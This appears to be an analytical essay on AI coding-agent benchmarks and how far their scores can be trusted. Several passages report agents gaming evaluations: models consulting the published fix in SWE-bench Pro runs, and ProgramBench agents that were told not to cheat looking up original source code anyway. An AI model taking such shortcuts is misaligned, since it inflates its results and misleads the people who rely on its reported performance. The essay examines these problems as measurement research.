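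The harness could account for a good part of the low starting point. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared the same models in OpenAI's Codex and in a plain harness that offers only a command line. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Some of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that enforced unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding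 test is broken* mentions a request that called for one space where the test expected two. Other tasks had misleading instructions, or tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is roughly compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's two counts fall to 23% and 25% if we subtract the tasks whose main fault was weak tests.

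### Why the score can exceed the share of sound tasks

An agent could pass 80.3% of the tasks even if 30% are broken, because it can pass a broken task. Weak tests let an incomplete fix through, and when the tests require a particular function name, the agent may guess the name from similar code nearby or remember it from training.

The published counts give a minimum for how often this happened. A score of 80.3% is 587 passes out of 731. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, so an agent with this score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. They named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 of the broken tasks. Even if the agent passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose tests or instructions should have made passing harder. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the two minimums are 56 and 26.

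Scores kept climbing after the audit. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the software vendor Morph, lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A score that high would require passing at least 175 of the 249 tasks the engineers counted as broken.

The reviewers may have been too harsh, in which case some of these passes are legitimate. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its totals but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily check. He wants every leaderboard to also report a score on the cleaner part of its benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, this second score would show how much of the rise remains without the broken tasks.

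### Agents that looked up the fix

Some agents passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by finding the published fix, because a task's environment could include later versions of the project that contained it. The startup Datacurve used a model to review about 90 runs for each of several models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 consulted the fix in more than 12% of their runs. Those runs accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models consulted the fix in around 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did so in none of the runs reviewed.

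These shares are rough, because 12 percent of 90 runs is only about 11 runs. They also can't be used to correct Anthropic's published scores, because the company may have tested its models in an environment without the fixes.

Evaluators responded by removing the later versions and restricting internet access. CAIS did both for SWE-bench Pro but warned that more capable models might find other routes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions for the older benchmark, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model, reports modifying the official SWE-bench Pro environment for the same reason. Scores obtained without such precautions aren't comparable with the rest.

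These measures do not address fixes that a model has memorised. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) lists April scores of 77.8% for Mythos Preview, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic rescored Mythos Preview after filtering out problems it might have memorised, and the model kept its lead. OpenAI warned of memorisation in its table but included no such check.

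The tasks from private code are a better test, since neither the code nor the fixes were publicly available. When Scale released the benchmark, the best model solved 17.8% of them. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached 51.5% by September 2026. A rise of 34 points on 276 tasks is almost nine standard errors. The harness may have changed, and OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so the private ones may have faulty tests too. Even so, the rise is more convincing evidence of progress than the 80.3%.

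### DeepSWE

Datacurve had its own benchmark to promote, DeepSWE, which it released in May 2026. It has 113 tasks on 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so there was no published fix to learn or look up. Agents work without internet access, and hand-written graders check what the finished program does instead of requiring a particular implementation. The reference solutions add 668 lines on average, more than five times as many as those in SWE-bench Pro, although the requests are less than half as long.

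To compare the graders, Datacurve took 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on each task three times and asked a model judge whether the patches worked. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, against 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. The 24% figure fits what OpenAI's engineers found about overly strict tests. The 0.3% figure is harder to believe. Shen and colleagues found that model judges often accept plausible but wrong patches, and such a judge would tend to miss the same faults as DeepSWE's grader.

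In May, GPT-5.5 led on DeepSWE with 70%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none of DeepSWE's tasks. VentureBeat suspects that contamination had inflated the SWE-bench Pro score, but DeepSWE's tasks are so much larger that a weaker model could fail them all even if its earlier score was accurate.

Datacurve soon revised the benchmark. On version 1.1, GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Fable 5 scored 70%, according to a June copy of the leaderboard (theanonymousone, 2026, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*). By September, several models had caught up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists their scores alongside results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

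| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% |

DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and even the gap between the top and bottom of the table could be due to chance. Terminal-Bench still separates the same models by up to 39 points. DeepSWE seems to have stopped being useful for ranking the leading models within about four months, while scores were still well below 100%. It is unclear whether the remaining quarter of the tasks are very hard or faulty.

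In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes. A later version of the index dropped DeepSWE as well, according to the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Agents became much better at making specified changes to existing code, including changes of several hundred lines. The results on the private tasks and DeepSWE make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to memorized answers.

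Anthropic reported that its models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 26 points, from 51.6% for Opus 4.5 to 77.8% for Mythos Preview. Over roughly the same six months, the company's internal record shows a rise of 50 points on its engineers' open-ended tasks. The models improved on both, but we can't tell from the benchmark whether progress on open-ended work was really faster.

Task selection is the main obstacle to using these benchmarks to measure open-ended work. When developers checked the original SWE-bench, they flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions, and SWE-bench Verified excludes every task with a serious flag. SWE-bench Pro kept vague tasks but had people clarify them first. Bug reports often leave the cause open, so these benchmarks do test some diagnosis. But they include a bug only if somebody has already fixed it by changing the code and written a test that confirms the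 fix, which rules out problems such as a network slowed by a failing machine.

Passing the tests also doesn't mean a patch is finished. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the passing patches.

DeepSWE's failures suggest that agents could miss requirements when given less guidance. Datacurve found that Claude models often missed part of a request that listed several behaviours, for example by adding a feature to only one of two versions of a component. The grader catches this because the request names both versions. An open-ended problem comes without such a list, so the agent has to work out that both versions need the feature.

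## Underspecified requests and code that a maintainer would accept

Even when a patch passes the tests, a maintainer (someone responsible for the project's code) normally reads it before either merging it into the official version or asking for changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much this review would lower SWE-bench scores. It hired four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review patches much as they would at work.

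The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Each model attempted the same 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed the tests. METR mixed these with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. It also had them review 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that this had happened in only one of the 27 tasks these patches covered.

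On average, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 35 points below the share that passed the tests. Since 56% of attempts passed, maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or 37% of the passing ones. They also accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a sign of how much reviewers' opinions vary, and divides the AI rates by 0.68 to correct for it. This shrinks the gap to 24 points, but maintainers would still reject roughly half of the passing patches.

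The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The 68% is also based on only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. If the true figure were 61% instead of 68%, the corrected share of passing patches that maintainers would merge would also be 61%, and if it were 75%, the share would be 50%.

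Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Because the last reason could be a matter of taste, METR also counted the patches that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The AI scores were again about half of what the tests had suggested, so fussiness over the final details doesn't explain the gap.

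Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed were poorly written. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Test scores can therefore rise some time before the number of usable patches does. METR estimates that the merge rate grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is unclear whether the gap was widening.

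The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR says better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Someone using an agent can also send it the reviewer's comments. However, a person has to read the code closely enough to write those comments, and under its internal rule Anthropic counts a session that needed such a correction as a failure.

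### How FrontierCode scores a patch

The newest model METR tested came out before most of the rise in Anthropic's success rate. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, applies a similar standard to 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, plus the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

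Each task has a weighted rubric. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them, and failing any one sets the score to zero. The other criteria only add or remove points.

Hidden tests check what the program does. Because the request leaves many details open, a language model can first adapt these tests to the agent's choices, so that a patch doesn't fail merely for giving a function a different name. This addresses the most common fault that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench Verified, but a careless adaptation could make a test too easy. A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A model judge grades how readable the code is and how well it follows the project's conventions.

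The agent usually has to write its own tests, which must fail when the grader runs them on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault. This check gets rid of empty tests, but some languages make it easy to satisfy. In C++, a test that calls a newly added function fails on the old code whatever it checks, because it won't compile.

One of the tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ tool. The agent has to send all the program's warnings through a new function, LOG_WARNING, which adds the word "warning:" and prints the message to standard error. Suppose the task had the following rubric. Its weights and most of its criteria are invented.

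| Criterion | Blocker | Points | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning appears on the error channel | yes | 40 | pass | pass |
| The program builds and passes the style checks | yes | 15 | pass | pass |
| The agent's own tests fail on the old code | yes | 15 | pass | pass |
| Only relevant files changed | yes | 10 | pass | pass |
| A warning of several lines uses a single call | yes | 10 | pass | fail |
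| Clear names and comments | no | 10 | fail | fail |
| **Score** | | **100** | **90** | **0** |

The second patch earned 80 points, but failing the blocker reduced its score to zero. Cognition runs each model five times on every task and averages the scores. If the five runs score 90, 90, 100, 0 and 0, the model gets 56% for the task, and its pass rate (the share of runs that clear all the blockers) is 60%.

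Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed the blocker on multi-line warnings. It sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and printed the others directly to the error channel. A user would see the same text either way, but the maintainer objects that if the project later sends its warnings to a file, the first line of each message will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. The objection is sensible, though in a real review the agent could fix the problem in a minute. FrontierCode doesn't allow a second round, so a zero can mean anything from a useless patch to one that needs a single review comment.

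In practice, the score depends almost entirely on the blockers. In a post on X, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% on the full set of tasks, so the average passing run earned 93% of the points.

Lu and colleagues claim 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-bench Pro, but they apply this figure to wrongly accepted patches in one place and to all errors in another. Each task's author also tested the rubric with a deliberately incomplete solution meant to cheat it and a different, correct solution that should pass. These are good precautions, but Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as they did SWE-bench's.

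### Scores within one version

Cognition published the first version on 8 June 2026 with results for three nested sets: all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 (called Main) and the hardest 50 (called Diamond). Opus 4.8 led with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%. Because the sets are nested, these scores imply that it solved roughly 87% of the easiest 50 tasks, 55% of the middle 50 and 13% of the hardest 50. An agent's overall score therefore depends heavily on how many hard tasks the designers include.

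The next day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that it scored 46.3% on Main and 29.3% on Diamond. Its 12-point lead over Opus 4.8 on Main is 16 points on the hardest 50 tasks and 8 on the other 50. With 100 tasks, the 12-point lead is a little over two standard errors if the two models tended to fail on the same tasks, so it is probably real. But the lead on the hardest tasks may be exaggerated. If Cognition ranked tasks by how badly existing models did on them, some would be among the hardest 50 because those models had been unlucky, and any new model would tend to do better on those tasks.

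Scores from this version can't be combined with later ones in a single series. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised benchmark allows legitimate use of the internet but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. LLM Reference lists scores on the revised version in *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, and in October it checked most of them against Cognition's data file. Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% in July, according to Anthropic's own documentation. Of the models released in September, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%, GPT-6 Astra 53.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 54.6%.

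So the best score rose by only 1.2 points between July and September. With 100 tasks, chance could easily explain both that rise and Fable 5.1's lower score. Cognition also reports each model's score at the effort setting where it did best. Effort is roughly how much the model reasons and does before it finishes. Picking the best result from four equally good settings could by itself raise a score by up to about 2 points.

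Two months is too short to show that progress had stopped, but more capable models might gain little on this benchmark because it penalises unnecessary changes. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all did best at medium effort. In The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers, explains that at higher effort Opus 5 tends to reorganise the surrounding code even when the task needs only a small fix. This is a real fault for a maintainer, because somebody has to review every changed line, but it is different from being unable to solve the problem, and clearer instructions might correct it. Some of the remaining blockers may also require choices that nobody could infer from the code, which is hard to rule out while the tasks are private.

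### Why scores fell in October 2026

On 27 October, Cognition replaced the benchmark with a harder one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of eight models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
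| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Version 2.0 has harder tasks than version 1.1, so a lower score on it doesn't mean a model got worse. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the projects are 25% larger. The tasks come from more projects, include security fixes and work on speed, and have 43% more blockers.

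Adding blockers would lower the scores even if each one were no harder to clear than before. If a model clears each blocker independently with the same probability, and clears all of them 54.6% of the time, it would clear all of them about 42% of the time (0.546^1.43) with 43% more blockers. Opus 5.5 actually scored 45.5%. The same calculation predicts 41% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 42.8%, but 31% for Kimi K3, which scored 17.7%. These estimates are rough, because real blockers overlap and the score isn't quite a pass rate. But the extra blockers could account for most of the fall in the two leading models' scores, while the larger and less explicit tasks seem to have lowered the other models' scores considerably more.

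As a result, the gap between the best and worst of the eight grew from 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0, and the other developers no longer appeared to have nearly caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Cognition has an interest in the ranking because it sells Devin, a coding agent that runs SWE-2. But SWE-2 fell from third to sixth, so Cognition probably didn't design the new version to favor its own product.

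Some of the new blockers test what Cognition calls thoroughness by requiring behaviour that the request doesn't mention but that an agent could infer from it and the code. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported bug has done what the request literally asked, but a maintainer would expect it to fix both. DeepSWE caught a similar fault only because its requests named both places. This is probably the change in version 2.0 that brings it closest to open-ended work, where the person asking often doesn't know how far the problem extends.

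Higher standards also make it harder to say what a good score would be. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project had merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original handled wrongly. Code that projects accept in practice may therefore fail a rubric meant to describe what they would accept. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. A score of 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 is about two thirds of the human level if careful human contributors would score 70%, and about half if they would score 90%.

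### Requests from real sessions and private code

Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's short requests to test agents, whereas CursorBench takes its requests from people's real work sessions in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Epoch AI describes CursorBench as the internal test suite of the company that makes the editor. Its tasks are ambiguous and involve several files. They include planning, finding bugs and reviewing code as well as editing.

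In early July 2026, Fable 5 led CursorBench 3.1 with 72.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%, according to Cursor. Fable 5's score rose from 64.2% at its lowest effort setting to 72.9% at its highest, at about three times the cost. By the end of that month Cursor had moved to version 3.2, on which i-SCOOP's *Claude Opus 5 launched* places Opus 5 within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score. CursorBench scores reflect only whether the work was correct, so unneeded changes may lower a model's score less there than on FrontierCode.

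Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task, while Opus 4.8 scored 63.8% at $7.59. The result may be accurate, but Cursor benefits from it, chooses the tasks from its own users' sessions, and could train its models on similar sessions that other developers never see. The leaderboard doesn't include the number of tasks. If there were 100, each score would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, and Cursor warns that small differences may not mean anything.

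Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks that test agents on private company code the firm licensed. In one, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses set their own tax rate, others want an outside tax service to calculate the tax from the buyer's address, and others collect none. Some customers are exempt whatever the business does. The agent has to find out which rule applies to each invoice, carry on if the tax service rejects an address, and report every paid sale to the tax service.

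The best agent, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. Each agent tried each of the ten tasks eight times, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra is four successes in 80 attempts. Repeated attempts don't make up for the small number of tasks. If an agent with Fable 5.1's score solved some tasks every time and others never, that score would have a standard error of about 15 points, and the true rate on work of this kind could be anywhere from below 10% to almost 70%.

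Specific Labs considers its requests about as specific as DeepSWE's, even though they look vague, and its tests require only behaviour that the request states or that an agent could reasonably discover. Yet Fable 5.1 scored higher on DeepSWE, at 67.4%. If the difference isn't due to which ten tasks were chosen, it probably comes from the companies' own rules and the number of connected services, which an agent can't have learned from public code. Specific Labs presumably gains if AI developers conclude that they need more private code to test or train on.

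Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* isolates the diagnosis that comes before a repair. It has separate parts for writing tests, reorganising code and answering questions about how a program works. The question-answering part has 124 tasks on 11 public projects, and 30% of them ask the agent to find the cause of confusing behaviour. Another kind of question asks what happens when maddy, a mail server, is set to give up after a few tries and the receiving machine never responds, including how long each try takes and what appears in the log. The agent has to run the program to find out, because reading the code isn't enough.

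When Scale first published results, the best models passed about 30% of the questions, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item in its rubric, so an agent that got each of ten independent items right 89% of the time would pass only 31% of the questions. A failed answer can therefore still be mostly right, although one wrong detail in a diagnosis can send an engineer to the wrong part of a system. In July 2026, Scale doubled the number of steps that newer models may take from 250 to 500, so part of any later improvement may come from the extra steps. Scale sells data to AI developers, so it benefits when a benchmark reveals a skill that they still need to train.

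### What a combined index hides

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Coding Agent Index. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in July 2026, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but it also makes it harder to see which kind of work an agent is good at. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the top of the July index but came last of eight on Real-SWE. Real-SWE is too small to prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is weak on companies' private code, but the result is relevant to a business choosing an agent for such code.

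Models' scores on an index can also change when its component benchmarks do, and Artificial Analysis has already changed its components at least twice. If an index weighted three benchmarks equally and replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with FrontierCode 2.0, Opus 5.5 would lose 3 points and Kimi K3 almost 9, though neither model had changed. A chart that joined the old and new scores would show both models getting worse and the gap between them growing.

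When benchmarks are weighted equally in an average, the one with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the ranking. Terminal-Bench separates the leading models far more widely than DeepSWE does, so it would determine nearly the whole ranking in an average of the two. As agents reach the practical maximum on well-specified repairs, an average that includes a harder benchmark increasingly ranks them by their scores on that benchmark.

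## Building whole programs without supervision

In most of the tasks described so far, an agent changes code that people have written. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether an agent can write a complete program with no human involved. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code.

One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with evolutionary trees. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program on any input but can't open the file to see how it works. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests, which it can run on its own code as often as it likes. It must write its own version in a programming language the benchmark assigns. Because it has no code to translate, it has to work out how to organise the whole program. Compaction lets a run continue far beyond a single context window.

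When the agent submits, the grader copies its code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the new program can't call the old one. The grader then runs hundreds or thousands of tests and compares the printed output with the original's. The agent succeeds only if every output matches exactly. On average, the agent has never seen 34% of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat in a trial, none succeeded with the current harness.

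### What the June 2026 scores cover

There are two configurations of MirrorCode, and their scores aren't comparable.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | all 25 | the 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages | six for small and medium programs | two, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | none | seven days |

The leaderboard has 30 tasks (15 programs in two languages each), and each model attempts every task three times.

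The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports results from June 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. All the models tested could reliably rebuild small programs like uuid, but none could rebuild a large one. These results include small programs, so they must come from the paper's configuration.

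Ten of the 25 programs are small. If every program counted equally, an agent that solved only those ten would score 40%. If Opus 4.7 solved all ten, its score of 56% would mean it also solved four of the 15 larger programs, so it would score 27% on a set without the small ones. The actual weighting may differ, but a model's leaderboard score is likely to be well below its score in the paper unless the larger budget makes up the difference.

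With 25 programs, a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 10 points, so Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The 26-point rise over the year is more convincing, at probably two and a half standard errors or more, because the same programs were presumably hard for both older and newer models, which reduces the noise in the difference between their scores.

### The gotree attempt

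The original gotree, the main example in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The *MirrorCode* page estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. If the engineer worked 40 hours a week, the agent was between 6 and 49 times faster.

The attempt was also a failure by the benchmark's own rule. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, and most biologists would probably agree. The rule is hard to satisfy for a big program because it has so many tests. An agent with a 2,000 in 2,001 chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all 2,001 only 37% of the time.

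Some failures are further from passing. The Decoder reports that failed attempts typically pass at least 90% of the tests, but with 2,001 tests, a 90% pass rate means about 200 failed tests.

One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. It presumably failed, since no model solved a large program. Agents may need even bigger budgets for such programs. *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's preliminary results, agents were still making progress on the harder tasks when they ran out of tokens.

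The original programs are open source, so the models probably saw the source code of many of them during training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they did show signs of having memorised. It concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but doesn't dominate them. Even a partly remembered design would help, because the agent's main difficulty is working out a structure for the program.

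### Why every model failed on ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents almost the same job, with very different results. Nine models each tried to rebuild 200 programs, and none of the 1,800 attempts passed every test. Opus 4.7 was again the best model, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks.

Opus 4.7 was tested on both benchmarks, and both require an agent to pass every test, so neither the model nor the scoring rule explains the difference. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, such as the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite, but half of its programs have fewer than 8,635 lines of code, about half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212. ProgramBench also lets agents choose their programming language, which should, if anything, make the job easier.

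The most important difference is probably that ProgramBench never shows agents any of the tests. Agents can run the original program and compare its output with that of their own, but they have to think of every comparison themselves. An agent working on MirrorCode can see that, for example, 40 tests are still failing, and keep fixing its code until they all pass.

Without failing tests, an agent has little evidence that its program is unfinished, which would also explain why agents gave up so early. ProgramBench allowed six hours and 1,000 steps per attempt, but Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model and $3.81 per attempt. Its gotree attempt cost about 66 times as much. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit. In 98.1% of attempts, the agent submitted its program before reaching any limit. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the limits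 didn't hold the agents back. That may be true of these agents in this deliberately minimal harness, but it doesn't show that more work wouldn't have improved their programs.

Higher spending alone did not produce better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, and reached 95% on fewer tasks. Sonnet 4.6 is a weaker model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending, but it suggests that extra effort helps less when the agent has no tests to guide it.

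The tests may also be unfair. A separate agent wrote them after reading the original source code, and it tried to make them exercise every line. The tests could therefore cover rare behaviours that someone who only runs the program might never come across. Yang and colleagues reply that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original program, but the agent would first have to know which command to run. Their audit found no tests that used undocumented options, though a documented option can still behave strangely on an input that nobody would think to try.

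A few unfair tests per program would make a perfect score impossible, but they can't be the whole explanation. If each program had only a few, good attempts would still pass more than 95% of the tests, and Opus 4.7 passed that many on only six of the 200 programs.

Because both benchmarks require perfection, small differences in accuracy can change the score a lot. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If tests were independent, an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would pass all 770 about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed in 46% of attempts. Real tests aren't independent, because many of them depend on the same code, but visible tests and long debugging could plausibly raise a score from near zero to near half. Running ProgramBench with two thirds of its tests visible and a bigger budget would show how much of the gap these two changes explain.

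### Shortcuts and the quality of the code

Yang and colleagues also gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine model judges reviewed each run, and by majority vote they flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 1% of GPT-5 mini's, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the first three models, so these rates are uncertain. Both benchmarks avoid this problem by blocking internet access.

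In another experiment, agents had to write each program in a different programming language from the original, which should make a memorised solution less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 points. The Claude models' drop is consistent with some memorisation, though they may have been worse at the new languages.

Passing the tests would not make these programs good replacements for the originals. Among attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, Yang and colleagues found that the agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals, and that 60% of them had all their code in three files or fewer. The programs are probably shorter partly because they lack features. Putting most of a program into one file also makes it hard for a maintainer to navigate, and neither benchmark penalises this.

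### Credit for part of the job

In ProgramBench's main score, a program that fails one test counts the same as a program that doesn't run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives partial credit instead. Its 46 tasks include repairing software that analyses climate data, reproducing published experiments and playing chess against a superhuman program. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each task into subtasks, each with its own score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w. The score for the whole task is the weighted average:

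R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If an agent completes four of a task's five equally weighted subtasks and half of the fifth, it scores 4.5/5, or 0.9. The benchmark counts a task as solved at 0.95, so this attempt narrowly fails. If the final subtask had double weight, the score would be 5/6, or 0.83.

The best model on this version, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks. Across 17 models, 50 of 782 attempts (6.4%) reached 0.95. Of the failures, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05.

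*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October, added 31 tasks, repaired faults in the old ones and extended the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks (48%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. Across all 15 models, 192 of 1,145 attempts (16.8%) succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the original 46 tasks (15%) in the first version and 14 of the same 46 (30%) in the second, plus one new task. Its success rate on the original tasks roughly doubled because of the extra time, the repairs and possibly different settings, so the increase from 6.4% to 16.8% between the two versions doesn't measure progress.

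Partial credit can also overstate how well an agent did. The new version has 30 tasks in which agents reconstruct a scientific or engineering tool from examples of what it does. Agents averaged 0.653 on these tasks with partial credit, but 0.221 on a strict pass-or-fail check. The designers chose which stages earn credit, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. A tool that gives wrong answers on new data may also be useless to the person who asked for it. Partial scores are more useful for comparing agents that would otherwise all score near zero, and for finding where they go wrong.

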